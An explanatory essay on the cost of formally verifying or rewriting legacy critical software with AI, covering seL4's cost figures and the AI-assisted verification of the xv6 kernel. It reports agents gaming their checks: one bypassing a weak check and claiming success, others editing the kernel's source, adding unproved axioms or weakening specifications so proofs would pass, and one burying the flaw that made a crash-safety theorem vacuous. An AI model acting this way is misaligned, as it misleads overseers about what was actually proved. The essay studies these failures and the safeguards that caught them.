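# The cost of formally verifying or rewriting the world's critical legacy software with AI

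## What verifying or rewriting a program involves, and where the money goes

Legacy critical software is existing code that was not written to be formally verified and whose failure would harm many people. Power grids, banks, telephone networks and governments depend on it, and it is often decades old. Much of it is written in C, which lets a program read or write memory outside the data it is meant to use. Memory errors of this kind account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on defending software against AI-assisted attack.

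Engineers have long had two ways to deal with dangerous mistakes in software. They can formally verify a program, which means proving mathematically, with a machine checking each step, that it meets a specification (a precise written statement of what the program must and must not do). Or they can rewrite the program in a language whose rules prevent such mistakes. Both take scarce expert labour, and most critical code has been neither verified nor rewritten.

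AI agents, meaning AI models that run tools, edit files and work through a task over many steps, now both verify and rewrite programs. Some people who build verification tools conclude that society could afford to do this for all critical code. Testing that conclusion requires looking at each cost separately, because AI greatly reduces some costs and barely changes others.

### One function, four guarantees

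The C function below copies a device's name out of a network message. The message is always 256 bytes long, and its first byte gives the length of the name that follows. The caller has set aside 16 bytes for the name.

```c
int copy_name(unsigned char out[16], const unsigned char msg[256])
{
    int n = msg[0];
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = msg[i + 1];
    return n;
}
```

A byte can hold any value from 0 to 255, and this code never compares `n` with 16. If a message gives a name length of 200, the loop writes 184 bytes past the end of `out`, overwriting whatever the program stores next to it. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this the "classic buffer overflow". An attacker who chooses those 184 bytes can sometimes control what the program does next.

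**Testing** means running the function on chosen inputs and checking the results. If a programmer tries only realistic names such as "pump-4", every test will pass. A fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random or mutated inputs) would trigger an overflow almost at once, because 239 of the 256 possible first bytes cause one. But tests only cover the inputs that were tried, and real faults often need a rarer trigger. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a Linux function that reads the self-description a USB camera sends. The function had a buffer overflow catalogued in 2008 and another out-of-bounds write catalogued in 2024, which attackers used to unlock phones.

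**A memory-safe rewrite** gives a different assurance, which is that the program accesses only memory it is entitled to use. If `copy_name` is translated line by line into Rust, a memory-safe language, the running program compares each index with the length of the array. Given the 200-byte name, it copies sixteen bytes and then panics, which is Rust's term for a deliberate stop. In C the same access is undefined behaviour, as the Rust Book's *Unrecoverable errors with panic* explains, and the program may carry on with corrupted data. The attacker can no longer overwrite memory in the Rust version but can still halt the device with one message, and in a pump controller that may be the harm that mattered. Rust also allows marked passages of unsafe Rust, in which the compiler does not enforce memory safety and the programmer must ensure it.

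**A proof of absence of run-time errors** guarantees that a program never overflows, reads out of bounds or uses uninitialised data, whatever its input. For the write to `out[i]`, the prover must establish that 0 ≤ i < 16 for all possible messages. The code ensures only that i < n and n ≤ 255, so the proof fails at the line with the bug. Adding `if (n > 16) return -1;` above the loop ensures that i < n ≤ 16. The proof then succeeds, and the function can neither overrun the array nor panic. However, the proof doesn't show that the function's output is correct. It would also succeed for a function that ignores the message and always returns zero, or for one that copies `msg[i]` instead of `msg[i + 1]` and so puts the length byte at the front of every name.

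**Functional correctness**, the guarantee that a program does what its specification says on every input, excludes both of those impostors. A specification for the repaired function could read:

- if msg[0] ≤ 16, the result is msg[0], and out[i] = msg[i+1] for every i with 0 ≤ i < msg[0];
- if msg[0] > 16, the result is −1 and `out` keeps its old contents.

The proof uses induction on the loop to show that after k rounds, the first k bytes of `out` equal bytes 1 to k of the message. This is trivially true at k = 0, each round preserves it, and at k = n it is the property to be proved. In C, the proof also needs an assumption that few programmers would think to write down, and that safe Rust already enforces. `out` and `msg` must not overlap in memory, because otherwise the copying would change the message partway through.

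Even this specification might be wrong. Suppose another part of the program prints the name as an ordinary C string, which ends at the first zero byte. A sixteen-byte name fills the array and leaves no room for the zero, so the printing code reads on into neighbouring memory. The proof of `copy_name` is still valid, because the specification allows a name that fills the array.

In industry, these guarantees differ greatly in price, so a price for "verified" software means little without the level of verification. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide to a provable subset of the Ada language, recommends proving the absence of run-time errors (the "Silver" level) as the default target for critical software. "Gold" adds proofs of a few chosen integrity properties. "Platinum" is full functional correctness, which AdaCore describes as "seldom applicable due to the high cost of achieving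 it".

### Why an untrusted author can write the proof

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, is a program in which people or machines write proofs and a small trusted core checks them. The core confirms that every step of a finished proof follows by a fixed list of logical rules, for instance that i < 16 follows from i < n and n ≤ 16. It does not search for proofs. The Lean Language Reference explains that in Lean the core must check the output of all automation, so a bug in the automation cannot get a false theorem accepted.

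That division lets an AI do the work. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model's hallucinations therefore do little harm, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the agent has to try again. *The Prover Is the Judge*, a 2026 account of AI agents writing security software, makes the same point about programs, which a prover can check "independently of who wrote the code". *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes verifying a whole operating system this way, with agents writing the proofs and Rocq accepting or rejecting them.

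A proof can be relied on only if its trusted base is correct, meaning the top-level specification, the proof checker, the model of the hardware, and any unverified tools. The checker needs more care than usual when an AI writes the proof, because an agent under pressure to succeed may try to bypass it. *The Prover Is the Judge* records an agent that circumvented a weak check and then reported success. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For the highest assurance, it advises users to write the theorem statement in a separate trusted file and run a tool, where the AI cannot interfere, to confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

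Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program get a false proof of any statement accepted (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). Kleppmann's remark that the checker is verified is only partly true for Lean. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved parts of the kernel correct and found a soundness bug in the process. Independent checkers reduce the risk, and the cost is small because the same few thousand lines of code can check everyone's proofs.

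The compression library zlib, used in countless devices, better illustrates where trouble lies. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a general-purpose AI converted zlib to Lean with minimal human guidance. The AI also proved that decompressing any compressed data under one gigabyte returns the original. That theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, but the conversion also had to pass zlib's existing tests. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing the result with 105 million fuzzing runs. These found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved anything. They also found a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, the C++ code underneath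 every Lean program, which the proof did not cover and which was part of the trusted base.

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" separate author from checker in the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. People then need to understand only the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines long, and not the AI or its proof. The paper's worked examples include translating C into Rust and replacing legacy code with verified code, which are among the programme's more tractable goals. For `copy_name`, the world model needs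 only assumptions about inputs and about what an attacker can do, whereas a specification that a household robot harms nobody needs a model of people.

### Proving old code or translating it

An owner who verifies old code in place keeps the working program and changes it only to fix bugs that the proof attempt exposes. But the original programmers didn't write the code to be easy to verify, and the proof needs a formal model of the source language, a mathematical account of what each construct does. C has such models. For COBOL, the old business language still common in finance and government, each vendor's dialect would need its own, and an attempt in the 1990s covered only "40% of COBOL", according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*.

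The US government officially advises translating software into memory-safe languages. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, calls such languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" for these vulnerabilities. Translation is attractive because safe Rust provides memory safety without anyone having to write a specification. But the owner then has a new program and must find out whether it behaves like the old one.

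Klaus's team tried both rewriting and verifying the USB camera code, with AI help at each step. They rewrote it in safe Rust, ran both versions on the same inputs until 54,019 runs showed no difference, and translated the Rust into Lean, where they proved that no input leads to undefined behaviour. As of August 2026, they had not finished proving the stronger theorem that well-formed input never causes a panic. Both versions also had the same bug. They computed a video buffer's size with a multiplication whose result can exceed 32 bits, so some inputs produced a size that was far too small or zero. Comparing a translation with its original cannot expose a mistake in the original, because the test treats the original's output as correct, so someone had to look at the size and ask what it should have been.

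### The terms of the bill

Either route can use the same accounting:

total = tools and language models (fixed) + specification + proof or translation + checking + upkeep + deployment

"Language models" here means formal models of programming languages. The cost of running AI falls under the work the AI does. Owners pay the fixed cost once for many programs, upkeep every year, and the other costs once per program.

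| Term | What it pays for | Can AI labour cut it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and language models | Provers, proof libraries, formal models of C or COBOL | Partly; some problems, such as concurrency, still need new ideas |
| Specification | Finding out and writing down what the program should do | Drafting, yes; deciding what people want, no |
| Proof or translation | Writing the proof or the new code | Yes, and this is where most of the claimed saving lies |
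| Checking | Computer time, comparison with the old program, human review of the specification | Partly; the final check must not depend on the AI's word |
| Upkeep | Repairing proofs and specifications whenever the code changes | Largely, for the proofs |
| Deployment | Integration, approval, installation, training | Some of the integration work; little of the rest |

Published projects report these costs in different units. They measure human labour in person-years, where one person-year is one person's full-time work for a year. They often report the size of a proof as a proof-to-code ratio, which is lines of proof divided by lines of the program proved. They measure AI labour in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies price their models. Companies charge less for cached input tokens, which the model has already processed and reads again.

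A large saving on one part of the cost can be a modest saving on the total. If AI cut the cost of proof a hundredfold and changed nothing else, the total would fall about ninefold where proof had made up 90% of it, and just under twofold where proof had made up half. Much of the disagreement about affordability is about the size of the other costs, for which there is far less data.

### The claim

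De Moura, who is optimistic about cost, argues that writing proofs by hand was too expensive to apply broadly, but "AI changes the economics. Proof is becoming practical at scale." He expects engineers to verify existing code first and then rebuild the critical software stack layer by layer, starting with cryptography, core libraries, storage engines such as SQLite, and compilers.

Kleppmann, a computer scientist, similarly predicted in December 2025 that "formal verification is about to become vastly cheaper" and so will go mainstream. He argues that for most systems the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of proving them absent, partly because users rather than developers bear much of the harm. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct, for instance, took 20 person-years. If proofs become cheap enough, proving a great deal of software correct would cost less than its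 bugs. Kleppmann grants that the challenge would then be getting the specification right, though he thinks writing one is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (November 2026) makes a version of this argument, in which engineers check a 25-line specification and rely on the proof kernel to check the code beneath it.

Sceptics reply that when proofs become cheap, the bottleneck shifts to specification and adoption, because somebody still has to know what the software is for, and operators of critical systems can be slow to install even urgent security patches. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, which took ten years to develop and has far fewer users than the unverified OpenSSL.

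## What proofs cost when people wrote them

Most claims about the cost of verification go back to one program, seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, while device drivers and most other services run on top of it as ordinary programs. In July 2009 a team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished proving that seL4's C code does what its specification says. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the work and its cost. Most of the other figures people cite come from the same team at other dates and measure different things.

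### What the seL4 proof covers

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly when the team finished, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. The Isabelle proof was about 200,000 lines long.

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, for example, decides what the processor works on next. The abstract specification requires only that the kernel pick some thread (a running strand of a program) that is ready, or else idle. The executable specification defines how the kernel searches for that thread, going through a set of queues in order of priority. The team wrote this level as a prototype in the functional language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The C code does the same search with pointers and packed machine words.

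The proof shows that each level refines the one above it, meaning that the lower level never does anything the higher level forbids. The team defined which detailed states correspond to which abstract ones. They then showed, for every kernel operation, that if a detailed state s corresponds to an abstract state σ and the code moves from s to s′, the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to s′. One such proof links the executable specification to the abstract one, and a second links the C code to the executable specification. Together they link the C code to the abstract specification.

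In the first refinement, about 80% of the effort went into invariants rather than matching the steps. Invariants are properties that hold before and after every kernel operation, and the team proved more than 150 of them. A simple example is that every back link in a doubly linked list points to the right neighbour. Any function that writes through a pointer might damage the list, so the proof has to cover the whole kernel, not just the function that edits the list. This is especially hard in microkernels because nearly every part depends on the others. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010), Klein expected application code to suit verification much better.

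Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and verification revealed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability.

The team later extended the proof to show that the abstract specification enforces security properties, such as that a program cannot change data it has no authority over. They also used a tool to compare the compiled machine code with the meaning of the C, function by function, so that the proof no longer relied on the compiler being correct. At a mild level of compiler optimisation, this worked for all the functions in the original proof except a few that interact directly with the hardware. At the more aggressive level that the kernel normally uses, it worked for 214 of 266 functions.

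The proof still assumes that the hardware works, that the assembly code is right, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation memory correctly. It covers about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out 1,200 lines of start-up code. It also applies only to a single processor core, because proofs about parallel programs are much harder.

### How many person-years?

Published figures for seL4 range from 2.2 to 25 person-years, and all of them are defensible.

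| Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing, documenting, coding and testing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype |
| 11 to 12 | The proof of seL4 itself; the higher figure roughly matches the two refinement proofs (11) plus the two specifications (0.5) |
| 20.5 | The same proof and specifications, plus 9 person-years on reusable tools, libraries and a formal model of C |
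| 22.7 | Kernel and proof together |
| 25 | An earlier, rougher total, which in Klein's account includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped |
| 8 to 10 | The team's estimates for building and verifying a similar kernel again |

The 20 person-years that Kleppmann cites therefore cover both seL4 and the tools built to verify it. Nearly half of that effort is a fixed cost, in the terms set out earlier, because later projects in Isabelle can reuse the tools. The 2014 paper estimates that a repeat would take 8 person-years, 2 for the kernel and 6 for the proof. That forecast assumes the same methods, and Klein's version also assumed the same team, whose members had by then spent years learning how to do the work. Even on that forecast, eliminating the proof effort would cut the total at most fourfold, because somebody would still have to build the kernel.

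These totals all exclude work done after the 2009 theorem. For that later work, Klein and colleagues report about 4 person-years for the security proofs, 2 for verifying the machine code, 2 for a language that describes how to set up a system on seL4, and 0.4 for a hand-optimised message-passing routine. Adding these to the 22.7 gives about 31 person-years for everything the team had proved by 2014.

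Specification probably took more work than these accounts suggest. The abstract specification took four person-months and the executable one took three, together under 3% of the 20.5 person-years. But the first refinement forced some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, about half of which concerned bugs in the algorithms or design. Much of the work of finding out what the kernel should do was therefore counted in the eight person-years of proof. The people writing the specification could also talk to the people designing the kernel, while the owner of a thirty-year-old billing system often can't talk to the people who designed it.

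The kernel's designers made other choices to ease the proof. They avoided `goto`, calls through function pointers and several other common features of C. They kept interrupts off most of the time the kernel runs, and they rearranged code when the verifiers asked. Klein and colleagues call that freedom to change the code an important factor in the team's productivity. Legacy code has none of these advantages, so seL4's cost per line is not a safe estimate for verifying old C in place.

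### What it cost in money

Klein and colleagues put the cost at $362 per line of code for all 22.7 person-years, and at $127 per line for repeating the work. Four years earlier, Klein had put it at about $700 per line for 25 person-years, under $350 for the 12 person-years spent on the kernel proof, and about $230 for repeating the work.

The labour figures are nearly the same in the two papers, but the cost of a person-year works out at roughly $245,000 in the first and $139,000 in the second. At the higher rate, the same 22.7 person-years would cost about $640 per line. The well-known claim that seL4 cost "less than $400" per line therefore depends on an assumption about pay, which people who repeat the claim rarely mention.

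It is also unclear what the $400 includes. Gernot Heiser, a leader of the seL4 project who blogs as microkerneldude, wrote that it leaves out the one-off investment in tools and libraries (*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, 2016). The 2014 paper's $362 includes that investment. That figure would fall to about $220 without the 9 person-years for tools, or rise to about $500 with all the later proofs added.

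*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by the defence contractor General Dynamics and members of the seL4 team, estimates that repeating the seL4 work would cost about $200 per line. That is well above the $127 in the team's own paper of the same year. The white paper concludes that affordability is no longer a barrier to security, but General Dynamics had an interest in that conclusion because it was planning to put seL4 into its products.

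### Against the price of certification

The team's favourite comparison is with the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products at seven assurance levels. The team cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for level 6 (EAL6), by which seL4 would have cost $8.7 million to certify. An early paper on seL4 gave the rule as $10,000 per line, which would put the cost at $87 million. The 2014 paper corrects that figure in a footnote, calling it an "embarrassing typo".

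The rule has little evidence behind it. Klein's source is a conference paper, *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World* (Hart 2004), which argues that Linux is not secure enough for military radios. Hart worked for Green Hills Software, which sells a competing operating system called INTEGRITY, and wrote that the costs of validating it "approach $1000 per line of code". The figure covers validation to a flight-safety standard as well as to the Common Criteria. Hart also published it four years before Green Hills Software (2008) announced the finished certification.

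The two prices also cover different work. *Integrity at EAL6+* (Ganssle, 2008) describes a certification process that took three years, including two in which the US National Security Agency tried to break into INTEGRITY with access to its source code. seL4's $362 does not cover any outside evaluators. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because the Common Criteria mostly concern security rather than functional correctness, and verification is only one part of certification. But he argues that proving full functional correctness is no easier than proving one chosen security property, and that verification costs more than any other part of certification.

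This reply is partly right. As Potts and colleagues point out, EAL6 requires only a semi-formal model of the design and an informal argument that the code matches it. Even EAL7, the top level, doesn't require a formal proof about the source code. If Hart's figure is even roughly right, seL4 provides more technical assurance for less money. But a buyer who needs a certificate must still pay for the evaluation, which has no standard price per line. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a US government audit of the scheme, found that vendors negotiate the cost with a laboratory, and that it varies with the assurance level, the scope of the evaluation and the product's design.

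For legacy software, a more relevant level may be EAL4, which, according to the standard Hart quotes, is the highest that is likely to be economic to retrofit to an existing product line. INTEGRITY and seL4 avoided retrofitting because their makers designed them for high assurance from the start.

### Against the price of an ordinary kernel

Heiser estimated in 2016 that seL4 cost two to three times as much as it would have without a proof. His baseline for an ordinary kernel was Pistachio, an earlier microkernel from a university team in Karlsruhe. The 2014 paper allows comparisons with other baselines. The table shows three figures for seL4's labour, each divided by the labour for an unverified kernel.

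| Unverified baseline | Person-years | seL4 with tools (22.7) | seL4 without tools (13.7) | Estimated repeat (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 itself, before the proof | 2.2 | 10 times | 6 times | 4 times |
| A standard cost model's estimate for code like seL4 | 4 | 6 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| Pistachio | 6 | 4 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |

Heiser's range matches the middle of the bottom row, which uses the baseline most favorable to verification of the three. He argues that even this baseline overstates seL4's relative effort, because Pistachio's designers experimented less and its total leaves out years of later work finding bugs. However, the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years without the proof, which suggests that a good team could write an unverified kernel with much less effort than Pistachio took. The seL4 team attributes some of that saving to the Haskell prototype, so preparing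 for the proof may have made the kernel itself quicker to write.

People also cite a much larger multiple, 25. It comes from a 2012 article comparing verified development with development that had no verification, testing or quality control. Toby (2015), a member of the team, guessed on the seL4 mailing list that someone had divided the old total of 25 person-years by the one person-year that a very simple kernel might take. He pointed readers to the 2014 paper instead.

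None of these multiples applies directly to legacy code. The owner has already paid for the program, so the whole cost of verification is extra, and it is justified only if the proof prevents enough harm.

### Other hand-made proofs, and the trouble with counting lines

The other proof that people cite most often is that of CompCert, a C compiler. Its developers proved that the machine code it produces matches the behavior of the source program, which took about six person-years. They wrote most of the compiler in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, so they could reason about it directly, whereas the seL4 team first had to build a mathematical model of C and its memory.

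Researchers often compare projects like these by their proof-to-code ratio, which is easy to compute and seems to measure how hard a proof was. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), Heiser calls the ratio "a meaningless metric". The sizes below come from his post.

| System | What its developers proved | Code (lines) | Specification (lines) | Proof (lines) | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
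|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Functional correctness of a microkernel | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | Functional correctness of a kernel that runs on several processor cores | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | That the core of a hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, protects each one's data | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6 | 14 |
| Ironclad | Correctness and security of small server applications and the software under them | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 5 | 9.5 |

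Heiser's main objection is that the ratio ignores how much the developers proved. A weak specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers might require only that the output has the same length as the input and is in increasing order. A function that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, would satisfy that whatever numbers it was given. Requiring every output number to appear in the input rules out that function, but still allows one that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification has to say that each number appears exactly as often in the output as in the input. The same correct sorting code meets all three specifications, but each stronger one needs a longer proof, so the most thorough verification has the worst ratio.

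Dividing proof size by specification size instead of code size changes the ranking. seL4 has the most proof per line of code in the table, but CertiKOS has twice as much proof per line of specification as seL4. Heiser doesn't trust this second ratio either, because proofs tend to grow faster than specifications, which makes large systems look inefficient beside small ones.

Proof style also matters. People wrote the seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM proofs step by step in a proof assistant. Ironclad's developers used Dafny, a language whose verifier uses an automatic solver for much of the reasoning, so many of the steps are never written out. Fewer lines can mean less work, and Heiser accepts that automated proofs take relatively little work when they succeed. But he argues that automatic tools can handle only much simpler specifications, and he sees almost no chance of one verifying something as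 complex as seL4 soon.

Sources disagree even on the length of the seL4 proof. The usual figure of 200,000 lines includes supporting libraries and tool-generated proofs, although the seL4 group's own statistics page describes all the lines as manually written. Heiser counts 165,000 handwritten lines. Using the larger figure raises the ratio of proof to code from about 19 to 23.

Heiser has an obvious interest here, since the ratio makes his own group's kernel look worst. But the group's later work supports the objection. It built a file system called BilbyFS in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is a correct translation. People then had to prove only that the Cogent program meets its specification. Heiser reports that they did this for two operations:

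- `sync()`, with 300 lines of Cogent and 5,700 lines of proof, a ratio of 19;
- `iget()`, with 200 lines of Cogent and 1,800 lines of proof, a ratio of 9.

By its ratio of proof to code, `sync()` was as hard to verify as seL4, but the two file-system operations took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines of code, against 1.4 for seL4. Part of the difference came from the file system's more modular design, and Heiser warns against drawing strong conclusions from 500 lines. Still, the comparison shows that proofs with similar ratios can take very different amounts of labour per line of code, even within one research group using one proof assistant.

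## What AI agents spent to verify a whole operating system kernel

In 2026, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, computer scientists at MIT, verified a complete operating system kernel in 102 days, using AI agents to write the proofs. Their paper, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, reports how many tokens the agents used, so we can calculate the verification cost per line and compare it with seL4's.

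The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system of 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It runs programs on several processor cores at once and, unlike seL4, contains a file system and drivers for the disk and the console. Kaashoek and two colleagues wrote it for teaching and did not design it to be verified, so in that respect it is closer to legacy code than seL4 is.

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof covers the bytes that the processor executes rather than the kernel's C source, so a compiler bug can't undermine it. To reason about those bytes, the researchers needed a mathematical model of the whole computer. They took the official formal model of a RISC-V processor core (RISC-V is an open processor design) and added their own models of shared memory, the disk, the console and power failures.

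The main theorem is that the kernel preserves a long list of invariants in every possible execution of a computer that starts with the xv6 binary in memory and the standard disk image on its disk. Kaashoek and Zeldovich conclude from this that no user program, however malicious, can corrupt the kernel's memory, and that the file system on the disk stays consistent if the power fails at any moment. They also conclude that the kernel never frees the same memory twice, jumps to an arbitrary address or breaks a device's protocol.

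On top of this they proved a theorem about what a person at the console can see. It covers the kernel together with seven small programs, including the shell that reads commands. A few cases show where its guarantee starts and stops:

- If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages, for instance when memory runs out.
- If the user types `echo again > f`, which saves a word in a file, and then switches the machine off and on, searching the file for the letter "a" has to print `again`.
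- If the user runs an unverified program in the sandbox that the researchers added to xv6, any output is legal until the next power cycle, because the program can write to the console and might even imitate the shell's prompt. After the power cycle the guarantee returns.
- If the user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell itself, any output is legal from then on, even after a restart. The kernel's own invariants still hold.

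The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a machine that froze on start-up would satisfy it. xv6 does respond when run, but no proof rules out a later freeze. The theorem also doesn't rule out information leaks, in which one process learns something about another's data. seL4's proofs do cover such leaks, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes. A payment system or a phone would need guarantees against both freezes and leaks.

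The proofs also depend on the hardware model, which is part of the trusted base. To check the model, the researchers ran 77 short tests on an emulator, and where possible on a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and compared the results with what the model allowed. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but two were serious. The model's disk carried out requests strictly in order, whereas the emulator's disk sometimes reorders them. The model also gave every core the same up-to-date view of memory, which real multi-core processors often don't. Rocq had accepted the affected proofs because they were valid for the inaccurate model. The researchers corrected both errors and had the agents repair the proofs.

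### How the proof copes with eight cores

If two cores each add one to a shared counter that holds 5, both can read 5, compute 6 and write 6, and one addition is lost. Kernels prevent this with locks, which only one core can hold at a time. But a proof that checked every order in which eight cores, a disk and a stream of interrupts might act would never end.

Concurrent separation logic avoids this problem by tracking ownership. Code may read or write a memory location only while it owns that location, and two cores can't own the same location at once. While nobody holds the lock, the lock owns the counter. A core that acquires the lock takes ownership of the counter and must return it when it releases the lock. The proof of the addition can then step through reading, adding and writing as if no other core existed. A general theorem, proved once, ensures that functions verified in this way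 also work when they run at the same time.

When code doesn't take the lock that protects some data, such a proof can't establish ownership of that data. In xv6, each process's record includes a pointer to its parent process, and a single lock protects all of these pointers. The function that cleans up after a finished process changed the pointer while holding a different lock. The researchers found this bug when the function's proof got stuck at the write, because the proof had not established ownership of the pointer.

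Working on compiled code makes the proof much more tedious. For example, one xv6 function divides a distance in memory, d, by 360, the size of a process record. To avoid the slow division instruction, the compiler shifts d right by three binary places, which divides it by 8, and multiplies the result by a constant M chosen so that 45 × M leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. Since d is always a multiple of 360, say 360q, the shift gives 45q, and multiplying by M in 64-bit arithmetic gives q. The proof has to include this argument because the compiled code no longer contains the division written in the C source. The compiled kernel has 8,725 instructions, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that verifying them by hand would have been prohibitively tedious.

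### Who did what

The researchers designed the logical framework and chose the main abstractions and invariants. The agents, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote the detailed specifications and proofs, and Rocq checked the proofs.

For each kernel function, the work went into four files:

1. A script, itself written with an agent's help, extracts the function's machine instructions into a code file.
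2. A specification file states what the function needs when it starts and what it delivers when it returns.
3. An agent writes a proof file showing that the instructions meet the specification. It runs Rocq, reads the errors, changes the proof and tries again.
4. A link file combines this proof with the proofs of all the functions that this one calls.

The links eventually lead to the address where the processor starts at power-on, where the separate proofs combine into one theorem about the whole machine. People don't have to read the proofs, and they can check the specifications of individual functions less carefully, because a wrong specification usually prevents the final theorem from being proved. They do have to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses, which total about 4,600 lines for the console theorem.

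In one case, the agents had separately proved the correctness of two ways of writing to the console, one for user programs and one for the kernel's own messages. Each proof assumed that its code had sole ownership of the console's output queue, so the proofs conflicted when the researchers tried to combine them in the final theorem. The conflict reflected a real bug in the kernel. If a program and the kernel wrote at the same moment, the queue could overflow.

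The median human prompt was 13 words long, and a typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof". In the longer prompts, the researchers told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, agents were "not at all good at" introducing suitable abstractions themselves. In the file system, for example, the agents wrote specifications directly in terms of the bytes in disk blocks, which grew so long and fragile that the agents could no longer complete the proofs. They finished after the researchers made them describe the disk in terms of files and directories instead. Agents also needed help with concurrency, particularly in deciding which lock should own which data. They were good at proving a function once it had a clear specification.

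Cheap proof attempts also changed how the researchers wrote specifications. They would ask an agent to prove a rough specification they didn't trust, expecting the proof to fail. It failed on the cases the specification had missed. The seL4 team had learned similar things from its proofs, but each attempt took a person weeks or months.

### How the agents failed

Several times an agent went into what the researchers call an infinite spiral, adding more and more lemmas and case distinctions without getting closer to a proof. One agent, assigned to prove that the kernel is safe whatever program a user runs, began formulating theorems about every instruction the program might execute and everything its memory might contain. The researchers typically watched a spiral for several days, then threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project, including recovery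 of the file system after a crash, took three attempts each. The researchers mostly blame themselves for this, because in each case they had not fully understood the problem when they set it.

Adding more agents sometimes helped. One agent had been stuck for about two days redesigning the proof for the buffer cache, which keeps recently used disk blocks in memory. The researchers asked a second agent to study the failed designs and a third to review the second's plan. This took about ten rounds of review over a few hours, and the original agent then finished the proof in two hours.

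Other failures could have produced a worthless proof. One agent couldn't verify the function that allocates a record for a new file, because a bug in another function made the required property false. The agent didn't notice the bug. In one attempt, it made the proof possible by editing the kernel's source code so that the allocation function kept a disk buffer it should have released. The researchers noticed only because the agent had no permission to upload changes to the official copy of xv6. In another attempt, the agent covered the gap by adding an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. An automatic report listing every axiom behind the final theorem exposed it.

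Neither attempt broke Rocq's rules, because a proof about an altered kernel is still a valid proof and mathematicians routinely use axioms. The proof checker therefore protects its users only if they also control which program the theorem is about and what it assumes. The researchers had met a similar problem early in the project, when they kept each function's specification and proof in one file. Agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it guaranteed almost nothing. Separating the files made it clear what an agent was allowed to edit.

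The most worrying mistake got through all of these controls. Towards the end, the researchers believed they had proved crash safety, but the theorem assumed that after every crash the machine restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk image. A real machine restarts with whatever the crash left on the disk, so the theorem was vacuous as a proof of crash safety. An agent had noted this in one bullet point of a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they asked an agent to archive the documents of completed projects and it replied that this one was not complete. By October the agents' design notes ran to 165,505 lines in 238 files.

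No proof checker could have caught this, because the proof was valid. The researchers then had the agents prove a real crash-safety theorem. But two leading experts on verified file systems had nearly finished with an empty one, which suggests that AI-written proofs still need careful human review of the final statement.

### What the proof found

The project uncovered 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in the `grep` search program, one in the official RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean. Several would be hard to find by testing, because they need rare timing or unusual hardware:

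- A process could crash the kernel if its working directory and the directory above had both been deleted and it then tried to move up a level.
- If a write to a file failed partway through, a program reading the file saw the new data for a while and later saw the old data again.
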